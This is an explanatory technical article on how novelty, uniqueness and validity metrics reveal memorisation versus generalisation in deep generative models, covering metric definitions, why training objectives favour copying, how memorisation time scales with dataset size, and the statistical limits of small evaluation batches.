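# Memorisation and generalisation in deep generative models: what the novelty, uniqueness and validity of samples show

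## What do validity, uniqueness and novelty measure?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a finite collection of examples and then produces new objects of the same kind. The examples may be photographs, sentences, molecules, crystals or graphs (networks of nodes joined by edges). A *deep* generative model learns with a neural network. Such a model can fail by storing the examples and reproducing them. A chemist looking for a drug that nobody has made yet has no use for a molecule copied from the training data, and copying photographs or text also raises privacy and copyright questions.

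The true distribution, *p*, assigns a probability to every possible object. The training set is *n* examples from *p*. The trained model has its own distribution, *q*, from which evaluators draw a batch of *m* samples. Guo and Zhao (2020), in *A Systematic Survey on Deep Generative Models for Graph Generation*, describe the aim for graphs as learning the distribution behind the observed graphs and then sampling new ones. Because *p* is unknown, evaluators must judge from the training set and the batch alone whether *q* resembles *p* or merely the *n* examples.

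### How the main types of generator work

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the software takes an example, corrupts it with a random amount of noise, and adjusts the network to improve its guess at the clean example. To make a new sample, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, used 250 such steps to make small photographs. Diffusion also works for graphs, where noise means adding and deleting edges at random.

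An autoregressive model builds an object piece by piece and predicts each piece from the ones before it. Language models work this way. A graph has no natural first piece, so someone has to turn it into a sequence, which Chen, Krimmel and Borgwardt (2025), in *Flatten Graphs as Sequences*, do by wandering through the graph at random and writing down each node along with its links to nodes already visited. A transformer (the type of network behind current language models) then learns to maximise the log-probability of the training sequences, token by token:

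$$\log p_\theta(s) = \sum_i \log p_\theta(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

An adversarial model, or GAN, trains two competing networks. The generator turns random numbers into candidate objects, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an object came from the training set. Training alternates between them until the discriminator can hardly distinguish generated objects from real ones. GANs are prone to *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces mostly a few kinds of object. Pölsterl and Wachinger (2019), in *Adversarial Learned Molecular Graph Inference and Generation*, found this in MolGAN, a molecule generator that rarely produced molecules lighter than about 115 grams per mole.

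None of these training objectives contains a term for novelty. Each one rewards resemblance to the training set, even when a sample is an exact copy. Evaluators therefore have to check for copying afterwards, usually by counting the copies.

### The three fractions

Suppose that *v* of the *m* samples obey the rules of the domain, that these *v* samples include *d* distinct objects, and that *k* of the *d* match nothing in the training set. Then

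$$\text{validity} = \frac{v}{m}, \qquad \text{uniqueness} = \frac{d}{v}, \qquad \text{novelty} = \frac{k}{d}.$$

*GuacaMol* (Brown, Fiscato and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark for molecule generators, uses these definitions but measures each on a different set of molecules. The generator produces 10,000 molecules for validity, then as many as needed to get 10,000 valid ones for uniqueness, then as many as needed to get 10,000 distinct ones for novelty.

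Papers define validity differently. Brown and colleagues accept a molecule if RDKit, a standard chemistry library, can parse its SMILES string (a way of writing a molecule as a line of text). *DMol* (2025) uses basic valency checks, which test whether each atom has a possible number of bonds. Pölsterl and Wachinger also require all the atoms to be connected in a single molecule. In their tests, the generator NeVAE got every valence right, but 88.2% of its outputs were invalid because they consisted of several disconnected parts. For planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing, *Vasicek Graph Diffusion Model* (2026) counts a graph as valid if it is connected and passes the Boyer–Myrvold algorithm, a standard check for planarity.

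Some domains have no yes-or-no rule for validity. *PolarFlow* (2026) leaves validity undefined for Twitter networks, because the plausibility of a social network depends on distributions, and for circuits, because nobody can tell from a fragment whether a circuit works. *Scaling Novel Graph Generation via Lightweight Structure-Guided Autoregressive Models* (2026) instead uses a classifier that predicts whether a generated graph belongs to the right family. Real graphs from that family pass 88% of the time and graphs from other families pass 15% of the time, so a generator that scores 85% does about as well as real data.

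Uniqueness depends on batch size as well as on the model, because a larger batch is more likely to contain repeats. MOSES, another molecular benchmark, measures it at fixed sizes of 1,000 and 10,000 samples, according to *A Comprehensive Benchmarking Platform for Deep Generative Models in Molecular Design* (2025). A hidden Markov model (a simple statistical generator that predates deep learning) scored 0.62 at the smaller size and 0.56 at the larger, in the MOSES results given in *Score-Based Generative Models for Molecule Generation* (2022).

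Two definitions of uniqueness that sound alike can give different scores. If a model produces the same graph 100 times, Guo and Zhao score its uniqueness at 1%, because one graph is left after duplicates are removed. Defining uniqueness as the share of samples that match no other sample would give 0%.

### When are two samples the same?

Measuring uniqueness and novelty requires a way to tell whether two objects match, which takes some work for graphs. A computer usually stores a graph as an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge. Renumbering the nodes can change the table but not the graph. Guo and Zhao say that a graph with 64 nodes can have up to 64! equivalent tables, or about 10<sup>89</sup>. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if some renumbering turns one into the other. *SPECTRE* (2022), whose planar-graph test many later papers reuse, treats isomorphic graphs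 as the same when measuring both uniqueness and novelty.

The alternative is to compute a canonical form, a standard description that doesn't depend on the numbering, so that matching only requires comparing strings. Brown and colleagues compare canonical SMILES strings. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (Yamada and Sugiyama, 2026) uses a canonical code for graphs with labelled nodes and edges. Each depth-first walk through a graph produces a list of edges, and the canonical code is the list that comes first in dictionary order.

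Both approaches can miss copies. Chen and colleagues point out that about 20% of molecules do not return to their original SMILES string after conversion to a graph and back, so an exact copy of such a molecule could be counted as new. Exact matching also misses a copy with one edge moved, which is presumably why *Scalable Hierarchical Graph Generation via Soft Community Structure* (2026) counts a graph as memorised if it is isomorphic or nearly isomorphic to a training graph.

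Other tests instead find matches too easily. Under the definition that Guo and Zhao report, a graph counts as a repeat if it is contained in another graph, so a large new graph that contains a training graph does not count as novel. *Scaling Novel Graph Generation via Lightweight Structure-Guided Autoregressive Models* compares rounded lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each graph, so two different graphs with the same rounded list count as one.

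Exact matching does not work for photographs, because even an obvious copy will differ slightly from the original in most of its pixels. Researchers instead choose a distance measure and a threshold. Marion and Wu, for instance, flag an image when its similarity to at least one training image exceeds 0.6 in a neural network's feature space.

### Why the denominators matter

Take a model that generates 100 graphs, of which 80 are valid. Of those 80, 45 are novel and occur once each, and the other 35 are copies of just 15 training graphs. The batch therefore contains 60 distinct valid graphs, and uniqueness is 60/80, or 0.75. Novelty is less clear-cut, because published definitions divide by different things:

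| Novelty counted among | Value in the example | Definition in |
|---|---|---|
| distinct valid samples | 45/60 = 0.75 | Brown and colleagues |
| valid samples | 45/80 = 0.56 | *A Comprehensive Benchmarking Platform for Deep Generative Models in Molecular Design* |
| all samples | 65/100 = 0.65 | *SPECTRE* |

(In the last row the 20 invalid graphs count as novel, since a training set of valid graphs cannot contain them.)

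The same model can therefore have a novelty of 0.56, 0.65 or 0.75, depending on the denominator. A reader who compares novelty scores across papers without checking the denominators can easily rank the models wrongly.

Many papers combine the three fractions into one score, VUN. *SPECTRE*, *PolarFlow* and Chen and colleagues all define it as the share of samples that are valid, unique and novel at once, which in the example is 45/100, or 0.45. *DMol* multiplies the three scores instead. Multiplying gives the same answer if each denominator is the previous numerator, because everything in the middle cancels:

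$$\frac{80}{100} \times \frac{60}{80} \times \frac{45}{60} = \frac{45}{100}$$

If novelty is instead measured among *valid* graphs, the product is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.5625, or 0.34. This penalises 20 of the 35 copies twice, because they are surplus repeats that lower both uniqueness and novelty.

Both cases turn up in published results. *Scaling Novel Graph Generation via Lightweight Structure-Guided Autoregressive Models* uses the chained denominators and reports 85.0% validity, 77.6% uniqueness and 75.8% novelty for one generator. Out of 100 graphs, about 85 would be valid, 66 of those distinct, and 50 of those new, which matches the reported VUN of 50% to within rounding. In the planar-graph results in *SPECTRE*, each fraction covers all the samples. GRAN, an autoregressive graph generator, scored 97.5% for validity, 85% for uniqueness and 2.5% for novelty. The product of these scores is about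 2%, but the reported VUN is zero. With a batch of 40 graphs, the scores correspond to one novel graph and one invalid graph, which must be the same graph because the VUN is zero.

*Cometh* (2024) prefers joint percentages to separate uniqueness and novelty scores, as a better measure of model performance. That seems right for ranking models, but joint percentages are less useful for diagnosing them. If a model has a VUN of 0.45 on 100 samples, it may have produced 45 valid graphs, all new, or 100 valid graphs, 55 of which are copies.

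Novelty among valid samples can also be high for a model that produces mostly invalid ones. In the MOSES results, a hidden Markov model produced valid molecules only 7% of the time, yet its novelty was 0.99. A variational autoencoder (a network that compresses molecules into short codes and learns to decode them) was valid 97% of the time and had a novelty of 0.69. Out of 100 attempts, the hidden Markov model therefore yields about 7 molecules that are both valid and novel, compared with about 67 for the autoencoder.

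A generator that has learned little chemistry rarely produces a valid molecule, and the few valid ones it does produce are rarely in the training set. Pölsterl and Wachinger call novelty among valid molecules hard to interpret for this reason. They instead divide by a fixed 10,000 and penalise any model that cannot produce that many valid or distinct molecules after repeated sampling.

### Memorisation, generalisation and a model that only copies

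*Memorisation* means that a model generates copies or near-copies of training examples more often than fresh draws from *p* would produce them. This comparison matters when the domain is small. QM9, a popular collection of small molecules, is a complete enumeration, as Brown and colleagues note, and Pölsterl and Wachinger train on 80% of it. If QM9 is the true distribution, a perfect sampler would generate a training molecule about four times in five, so its novelty would be about 0.2 even though it had memorised nothing.

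*Generalisation* means that the samples follow *p*, including parts of *p* that the training set does not contain. Marion and Wu split this into novelty and *fidelity*, which is how closely the samples follow the true distribution, whether or not they are copies. A model needs both. Pure noise is perfectly novel because it never repeats a training example, but it has no fidelity. Only copying the training data gives high fidelity but no novelty.

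Validity does not measure fidelity, which is how closely the generated molecules match the distribution of real ones. The model in *Score-Based Generative Models for Molecule Generation* generated only valid, novel molecules. But its Fréchet ChemNet Distance, which compares generated molecules with real ones using features from a neural network, was 39.84, against 0.09 for the variational autoencoder (lower is better).

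The copying extreme is simple enough to write down exactly. A *training-set resampler* picks training examples at random, with replacement, and does nothing else. Yamada and Sugiyama, who call it a graph-level bootstrap, give its distribution as

$$\hat{P}(G) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[G = G_i],$$

so each training graph has probability 1/*n* (if there are no duplicates) and everything else has probability zero. They argue that a close match on any single summary statistic of the graphs cannot separate recall from learning unless one knows how the resampler scores on it. The logic carries over to other metrics. If a resampler can achieve a score, the score is no evidence of learning.

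Brown and colleagues ran such a sampler on drug-like molecules. Its validity was 1.000 and its uniqueness 0.997. On their rescaled version of the ChemNet distance, where higher is better, it scored 0.929 and beat all five real generators, the best of which scored 0.913. Only its novelty score, 0.000, showed that it was copying training molecules.

One can even predict how unique a resampler's output will be. Each training example escapes all *m* draws with probability (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*m*</sup>, so the expected uniqueness is

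$$\frac{n}{m}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{m}\right].$$

A program that only copies training examples at random, with replacement, has an expected uniqueness very close to 1 when it makes 10,000 draws from more than a million training molecules. With 40 draws from 128 training graphs, the sizes in the planar-graph test, its expected uniqueness is 0.86. GRAN's uniqueness in that test was close to this, at 0.85, and *SPECTRE* concludes that GRAN had memorised the training graphs.

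In practice, most people read the three numbers more simply. Low uniqueness can indicate that a model has collapsed onto a few typical molecules, and low novelty that it has overfitted, according to the guide to metrics in *Heterophily-informed Message Passing* (2025). *Beyond Flat Walks* (2026) splits VUN into its parts to tell invalid output from repetition and memorisation. *Balancing Symmetry and Efficiency in Graph Flow Matching* (Honoré, Carballo-Castro and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement, treating validity as a proxy for convergence, and uniqueness and novelty as indicators of memorisation. On this reading, rising validity means that training is working, and falling uniqueness and novelty mean that the model has begun to copy. However, *Same Graph, Different Likelihoods* (2026) reports training runs on 128 planar graphs in which VUN kept rising, only because validity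 did, while the loss on graphs outside the training set got worse.

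## Why does training lead to copying, and when does it begin?

A generator that only copies its training data would do best on its training objective. Useful generators exist because training normally ends, or gets stuck, well short of that optimum. The time a model can train before it starts to copy depends mostly on the size of its training set, and in most experiments doubling the set roughly doubles that time.

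### The training objective favours a copier

Suppose an autoregressive model has four distinct training examples. If it generates only those four, equally often, each has a probability of 1/4. If half of its output is new, each training example can have a probability of at most 1/8, so the model gets a worse training score however good the new objects are. For *n* examples, the average log-probability that training maximises splits into two parts:

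$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(x_i) = -H(\hat{P}) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat{P}\,\|\,q)$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the training-set resampler. Its entropy, $H(\hat{P})$, does not depend on the model. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution *q* is from the resampler. It is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible model is the resampler.

Diffusion models reach the same end by a different route. Their loss is the squared distance between the network's guess at the clean example and the original. Any of the training examples could have produced a given noisy input *x*, though some are much likelier sources than others. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the examples, weighted by how likely each is to be the source. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, this is

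$$D^*(x,\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, call this the memorising denoiser. Most of the theory uses an equivalent quantity, the *score*, which is the direction in which the logarithm of the probability density rises fastest:

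$$s(x,\sigma)=\frac{D^*(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}=\nabla_x \log\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{N}(x;\,x_i,\sigma^2 I)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is a mixture of Gaussians with one bump centred on each training example. Its score is the *empirical score*.

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) show in *Beyond Sample Copying* that at very high noise the optimal denoiser gives every training example the same weight, so its best guess is the average of the whole training set. As the noise approaches zero, all the weight shifts to the nearest training example. Generation always finishes at low noise, so every sample ends up at a training example.

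*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* proves that the true distribution's score does not minimise the training loss on a finite dataset. A network that had learned the true score exactly could therefore still lower its loss by starting to copy the training data.

### An example with two training points

Take a training set of just two numbers, −1 and +1. After common factors cancel, their weights are proportional to $e^{-x/\sigma^2}$ and $e^{x/\sigma^2}$, so the optimal denoiser is

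$$D^*(x,\sigma)=\frac{e^{x/\sigma^2}-e^{-x/\sigma^2}}{e^{x/\sigma^2}+e^{-x/\sigma^2}}=\tanh\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose the denoiser receives the noisy input 0.3. If σ = 1, either −1 or +1 could easily be the source, and the denoiser returns 0.29. If σ = 0.3, the source is almost certainly +1, because reaching 0.3 from −1 would take noise of more than four standard deviations. The denoiser then returns 0.997, which is practically a copy of the training example.

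Whether that is a mistake depends on where the two numbers came from. Suppose they came from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, for which 0.3 is a perfectly ordinary value. The best denoiser for that distribution is *x*/(1 + σ²), and it behaves quite differently at low noise:

| Noise σ | Optimal for the two training points | Optimal for the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
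| 0.3 | 0.997 | 0.28 |

At high noise the two denoisers agree, so a network can learn from the training set at those noise levels without learning to copy it. At low noise the bell-curve denoiser barely changes an input of 0.3, while the other denoiser moves it to +1.

### Why a perfect fit does more harm than in supervised learning

In supervised learning, a network learns to predict a label or a number for each input, and a perfect fit to the training data can be harmless. A curve can pass through every noisy measurement and still predict well between them. Researchers call this *benign overfitting*. In a related effect, *double descent*, error on new data rises as a model grows, then falls again once the model is large enough to fit all the training data.

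Regression and denoising differ in how much of the function the training data determine. In regression, *n* measurements fix the curve at only *n* points, so it can be smooth between them. In denoising, the added noise spreads each training example over the whole space of inputs. A perfect fit then determines the network's output everywhere, so the network cannot fit the data perfectly and also give a better output between the examples.

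Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, turned this into a theorem that holds for any network architecture. A network's score cannot be close to both the empirical score and the true score unless those two are close to each other. With a standard weighting of noise levels, both errors can be small only if

$$n \ge \left(8\,\sigma_{\min}\sqrt{d}\right)^{-d'/2},$$

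where σ<sub>min</sub> is the lowest noise level in training, *d* is the number of values in each example, and *d′* is roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary. If the expression in brackets is 0.1 and *d′* is 20, the model needs at least ten billion examples. Farghly and colleagues also trained U-Nets (a standard type of image network) of increasing width on small photographs until the loss stopped falling. The narrowest produced poor images, wider ones produced good new images, and the widest produced copies. There was no second improvement at large sizes.

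Early stopping, which means ending training before the loss reaches its minimum, helps diffusion models for a different reason than it helps regression. In regression, it keeps a model from fitting random errors in the measurements. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) proves that, relative to the empirical score, the leftover noise in the denoising problem is exponentially small in the dimension of the data, so there is almost no random error to fit. Early stopping helps diffusion models because a model that reached the minimum loss would copy its training data.

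### When copying begins

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured the onset of copying most directly. They trained a 4-million-parameter U-Net on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale, 32-by-32-pixel faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. At each of 40 points in a run, they generated 10,000 faces and counted as copies those much closer to one training image than to any other. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares neural-network features of generated and real images and is lower for better samples.

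Quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps *per training image*. The length of the useful window between these two times therefore depends on the dataset:

- With 1,024 images, copying should begin at about 307,000 steps, so the window runs from 100,000 to 307,000.
- With 32,768 images, it should begin at about 9.8 million steps, which makes the window almost 50 times as long.

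The 1,024-image run fits this well. None of its samples were copies after 190,000 steps, but 47.2% were after 1.62 million. With 32,768 images, the losses on training and unseen images were still close after 11 million steps. By the same arithmetic, with fewer than about 330 images, copying would begin before the model could generate good faces.

When Bonnaire and colleagues doubled the width of the network, it reached both points in roughly half the time. The dataset size at which the window first opens therefore stayed about the same, at least for networks with 1 million to 16 million parameters.

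Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same pattern in much larger networks. They trained diffusion models with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. By the end of training, after 262,144 steps, the share of samples that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100% for the smaller ones. The model trained on 16,384 images produced no copies in the samples taken when its losses on training and unseen images began to separate, and its FID at that point was 5.4, the best of the run.

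Their largest run had only 16 steps per training image in total, yet it had begun to copy. The figure of 300 steps is therefore specific to the CelebA experiments, which used a different network and a slower optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the network). The *memorisation time*, the number of steps before copying begins, is still proportional to the number of training images, and that is enough to plan a training run. Favero and colleagues measured it on sets of up to 2,048 images. Extrapolating to 16,384 images gave a prediction within 12% of the time they measured directly.

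The pattern also holds for text. Favero and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden characters, on 64 to 1,024 passages of 256 characters each from text8, a collection of Wikipedia text. They measured copying by comparing each generated passage, character by character, with the closest training passage. The model first got better at predicting unseen text and later reproduced training passages with a few wrong letters. The memorisation time again grew in proportion to the number of training passages.

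A model that isn't copying yet may still depend heavily on its particular training images. To check, Favero and colleagues trained two models on two sets of 2,048 CelebA faces with no images in common, and started both from the same random noise. Before copying began, the models generated nearly identical faces. Afterwards the faces diverged, and each model's output moved towards its own training set. The early similarity is good evidence that the models had learned something about faces in general. It is weaker evidence of quality, because two models can produce the same flawed face, and some of these faces were visibly inconsistent.

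Autoregressive models have a memorisation time too. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained diffusion models and GPT-style transformers on artificial data that obey known rules. For one of the diffusion models, the memorisation time was about

$$35\,N^{1.14}$$

steps for *N* training examples, or roughly 460,000 steps for 4,096 examples. Doubling the data multiplies this by about 2.2, slightly more than proportionality would predict. Making the rule harder barely changed when copying began, but it greatly delayed learning of the rule. With a hard enough rule and too little data, the model began to copy before it had learned the rule at all.

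The memorisation time marks when the first copies appear, but the model starts copying some training examples later than others. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), more typical examples tended to appear among the samples earlier. Duplicates cannot explain this order, because every example in the dataset was unique.

### Why more data delays copying

Favero and colleagues explain the proportionality by splitting the empirical score into the true score, which doesn't depend on which examples are in the training set, and a remainder, which does. At low noise, the remainder is a separate pull towards each training example, confined to a small region around it. In the two-point example, this pull moves 0.3 to 0.997 instead of leaving it near 0.28.

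Gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting a network in the direction that lowers its loss) learns the two parts at different speeds. The analysis uses kernel regression, a simplified model of a neural network in which the error is a sum of fixed patterns. After training time τ, a pattern's remaining error is proportional to $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, so learning it takes about 1/λ. The rate λ is larger for patterns that more of the training data support.

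The true score is made of broad patterns, such as the two eyes at about the same height in nearly every photograph of a face. Adding more faces does not change the average support for that pattern, so λ and the time needed to learn the pattern stay the same. This matches the constant 100,000 steps in the CelebA experiments.

The pull towards one particular face has support from that face alone, which is 1/*n* of the data. Its rate is therefore about *n* times smaller. Favero and colleagues calculate that

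$$\lambda \approx C\,\frac{\sigma^{\nu}}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau_{\mathrm{mem}} \gtrsim \frac{n}{\sigma^{\nu}},$$

where *C* is a constant and ν depends on how smooth the kernel is (1 or 2 in two common cases). Halving the noise level therefore doubles or quadruples the time needed to fit the pull at that level.

This is a lower bound for kernel regression, which leaves out the changes that real networks make to their internal features during training. But Favero and colleagues found the same scaling when they trained small networks, including ones that could change their features. Bonnaire and colleagues had reached a similar result for networks with a fixed, random first layer. In those networks, the learning times fall into two separate groups, one constant and one proportional to *n*.

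### Is repetition the cause?

A simpler explanation would be that a model copies an image once it has processed that image often enough. In a larger training set, each image comes up less often, so copying would start later. The main CelebA experiments cannot rule this out. For training sets of at least 512 images, each step used a batch of 512, and copying began after 300 steps per training image. Each image had therefore come up about 150,000 times before copying began, whatever the size of the dataset.

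Bonnaire and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 128 to 512 images and used the whole training set at every step. After a given number of steps, every image had been used equally often, whatever the size of the dataset. The memorisation time still grew in proportion to the size of the dataset, whereas copying would have started at the same step in every run if repetition were the cause. Each image in the set of 512 was used about four times as often before copying began as each image in the set of 128.

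The 1/*n* argument accounts for this, because an image's average weight per training step does not depend on batch size. In a full batch, every image contributes to every step with a weight of 1/*n*. In a batch of *B* images, a given image is present in a fraction *B*/*n* of the steps and has a weight of 1/*B* when it is, which again averages to 1/*n*. Favero and colleagues also report that switching from small batches to full batches left the memorisation time essentially unchanged.

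However, one result on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the repetition account. Marion and Wu varied the batch size from 16 to 128 and found that the time before copying began was inversely proportional to batch size. Their optimiser, Adam, may be part of the reason, because it rescales each step according to the recent size of the gradients, and small batches make gradients noisier. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The full-batch experiments show that repetition cannot by itself explain why larger datasets delay copying, but how often the model sees each image may still matter when batches are small.

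*First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) notes that memorisation cannot occur if training uses each clean example only once, with a single draw of noise. The number of exposures needed is not fixed for every network. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), classifiers trained with a fixed batch size needed fewer passes over each example as the dataset grew, with the number falling towards a limit.

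### Other explanations for why models do not copy

A network that fitted the empirical score exactly could only copy its training data, so explaining new samples requires explaining why trained networks fall short of that fit. Even a crude error is enough to produce new samples. Kaiser and Kollmann model an imperfect network as one that treats each training point as a small cloud of width δ. In the two-point example with σ = 0.3, setting δ = 0.5 changes the output for an input of 0.3 from 0.997 to 0.41, so the sample no longer moves almost all the way to +1.

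The proposed sources of this error differ most in what they predict if training never ends:

| Explanation | Obstacle to learning the empirical score | Prediction for unlimited training |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Detail specific to one example is slow to learn | The model eventually copies |
| Capacity | The network is too small to store every example | No copying if the dataset is large enough |
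| Learning rate | Steps are too large to settle into a narrow minimum | No full copying while the rate stays high |
| Architecture | Each pixel depends on limited information | No copying if that information cannot identify one example |

**Capacity.** *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* proves that a network needs to grow with the number of training examples to represent the empirical score, whereas the true score has a more compact representation. Removing some of the weights from diffusion transformers reduced memorisation while preserving sample quality, which suggests that spare capacity contributes to copying. According to *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises from a Regularized Representation Space*, a simplified network uses its capacity to store the raw training data when it memorises, and to capture statistics of clusters in the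 data when it generalises.

Buchanan and colleagues used a model's capacity to predict when it would switch to copying. Their data came from a known mixture of Gaussian clusters, and their models had a limited number of adjustable centres. They calculated the training loss when the centres stored as many training points as possible and when they represented the true clusters. The model size at which storing points began to give the lower loss accurately predicted where trained models switched to copying.

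A model needs enough capacity to copy its training set, but among models that have it, training time determines when copying begins. The 500-million-parameter models that Favero and colleagues trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 sets had enough capacity, since they eventually produced only copies. Yet they started copying only after a period in which they improved on unseen images.

**Learning rate.** The empirical score changes abruptly between training examples, so the corresponding minimum of the loss is narrow. Gradient descent with large steps jumps out of narrow minima. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) proves that a large enough learning rate prevents full memorisation, but only for two-layer networks and one-dimensional data. Marion and Wu found that higher learning rates delayed copying relative to the amount of training, but they saw this effect during training, whereas the theory concerns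 where training finally settles. Bonnaire and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed and still saw copying begin later with more data, so a limit on step size cannot cause that delay.

**Architecture.** Many image networks rely heavily on nearby pixels. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) studies an idealised denoiser that computes each pixel from a small patch of the noisy image. This denoiser applies the same weighted average as the empirical score, except that the weights depend only on the patch. Many training images may contain a similar patch, so different parts of the output can draw on different images, and the result can be new.

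Their theory gives an exact condition for copying. The idealised model copies when the patch contains more information about the original image than the logarithm of the number of training images. For 32,768 images the threshold is 15 bits, just enough to identify one of them. Patches become more informative as generation removes noise, so they have to shrink during generation for the model to avoid copying.

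Hunt and colleagues then compared this model with real U-Nets and diffusion transformers on four image datasets. Given the same starting noise, the idealised model predicted the individual images that the networks generated. The agreement was closest after about 10 to 30 passes through the training data, with an *r*² of around 0.9, and slowly declined as training continued. The model therefore explains what networks learn early on better than it explains why they don't copy later. Farghly and colleagues point to another built-in restraint, which is that the score has to vary smoothly across noise levels. This makes it harder to fit the sharp pull at the lowest levels.

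These explanations can all be true of the same network. Marion and Wu think the question of why large diffusion models rarely copy is mostly settled. On their account, the memorisation time for a large dataset is longer than anyone trains. They think it is harder to explain what a network learns before that point. The patch model is one of the few theories that predict this image by image.

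## Do novelty and uniqueness always fall together?

Novelty and uniqueness do not always fall together. Every copy of a training example lowers novelty, but uniqueness falls only when the same output appears more than once in a batch. A model can copy many examples from a large training set without repeating any, and it can also produce one new object repeatedly. The two scores tend to fall together when the training set is small, as it was when Honoré and colleagues trained graph generators that were given the node numbering.

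### How node numbers help a model copy

A path of three nodes can be stored in three ways, depending on which number the middle node has. A generator with *permutation symmetry* gives all three versions the same probability. Its network is *equivariant*, which means that renumbering the nodes of the input renumbers the output in the same way and changes nothing else:

$$f(P\cdot G) = P\cdot f(G) \quad \text{for every renumbering } P.$$

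Honoré and colleagues started from an equivariant generator that Qin, Madeira and colleagues introduced in *DeFoG* (2024). The generator uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, to turn a random graph into a clean one in many small steps. The software also gives the network the probability that a random walk gets from one node to another in a given number of steps, which helps the network detect the graph's structure. Renumbering the nodes does not affect these probabilities.

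Honoré and colleagues replaced them with position labels, lists of sines and cosines computed from a node's number alone. The network can then distinguish node 5 from node 12 regardless of the edges. It can also learn that nodes 5 and 12 share an edge in some training graph, a shortcut that works only for the stored numbering.

They had two ways to weaken this shortcut. One was to rescale the labels:

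$$p_i(\lambda) = \lambda\,\bar{p} + (p_i - \bar{p}).$$

Here $p_i$ is the label of node *i* and $\bar{p}$ is the average label, which is the same for every node. Raising λ makes the part that differs between nodes relatively smaller, and λ = 1 leaves the labels unchanged. The other method was to renumber the training graphs at random every χ epochs (full passes through the training set).

### Results on stochastic block model graphs

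A stochastic block model (SBM) graph consists of communities with many edges inside them and few between them. The standard dataset comes from *SPECTRE* and has 200 graphs, 128 of them for training. The software decides whether a generated graph is valid by inferring its communities and checking their number, sizes and edge density against the settings used to generate the dataset.

With position labels, the model produced valid graphs earlier than the baseline, but novelty and uniqueness then fell. A larger λ delayed the fall. Renumbering every 10 epochs delayed it further, but combined with a large λ it also slowed learning.

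Honoré and colleagues also reversed the fall in novelty and uniqueness by renumbering the graphs more and more often during training. Switching to full symmetry gradually gave the best score, but switching suddenly badly damaged the samples. Tripling the training set with renumbered copies brought no benefit.

The table gives the highest VUN each setting reached. The last column compares graph statistics, such as the number of edges per node, with those of the test graphs, where a value of 1 is ideal.

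| λ | Epochs between renumberings | Best VUN | Epoch | Statistics ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | changes during training | 0.975 | 9,000 | 1.25 |
| 1 | never renumbered | 0.925 | 4,000 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.925 | 10,000 | 3.16 |
| 5 | never renumbered | 0.900 | 6,000 | 2.36 |
| baseline, no position labels | never renumbered | 0.900 | 21,000 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.850 | 12,000 | 1.63 |

Honoré and colleagues report stronger performance than the baseline with 19% of the training epochs (4,000 instead of 21,000). At the speeds they give, training would take about 5.6 hours instead of 33. But this run used unmodified labels and no renumbering, so it had no measure to limit copying. It reached its best score before novelty and uniqueness fell, so it supports early stopping more than controlling symmetry.

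### How much can 40 graphs show?

All six VUN scores are multiples of 1/40. Honoré and colleagues list 40 generated graphs for each of their other four datasets, and Qin and colleagues, whose evaluation they follow, also use 40 for SBM graphs. The number comes from *SPECTRE*, which generates as many graphs as the test set contains. So the best setting had three more passing graphs than the baseline, 39 out of 40 compared with 36.

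The standard error of a fraction *p* measured on *m* independent samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}},$$

which is 0.047 for *p* = 0.9 and *m* = 40. The gap of 0.075 between the best setting and the baseline is only about 1.4 times its own standard error. The two batches contain five failures between them, and chance alone would split five failures at least as unevenly as four to one about 36% of the time. The better statistics ratio is some further evidence for the best setting, but it comes from an equally small batch.

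The formula can be checked directly against results from Qin and colleagues, who generated five batches of 40 SBM graphs from one model and found a mean VUN of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.051.

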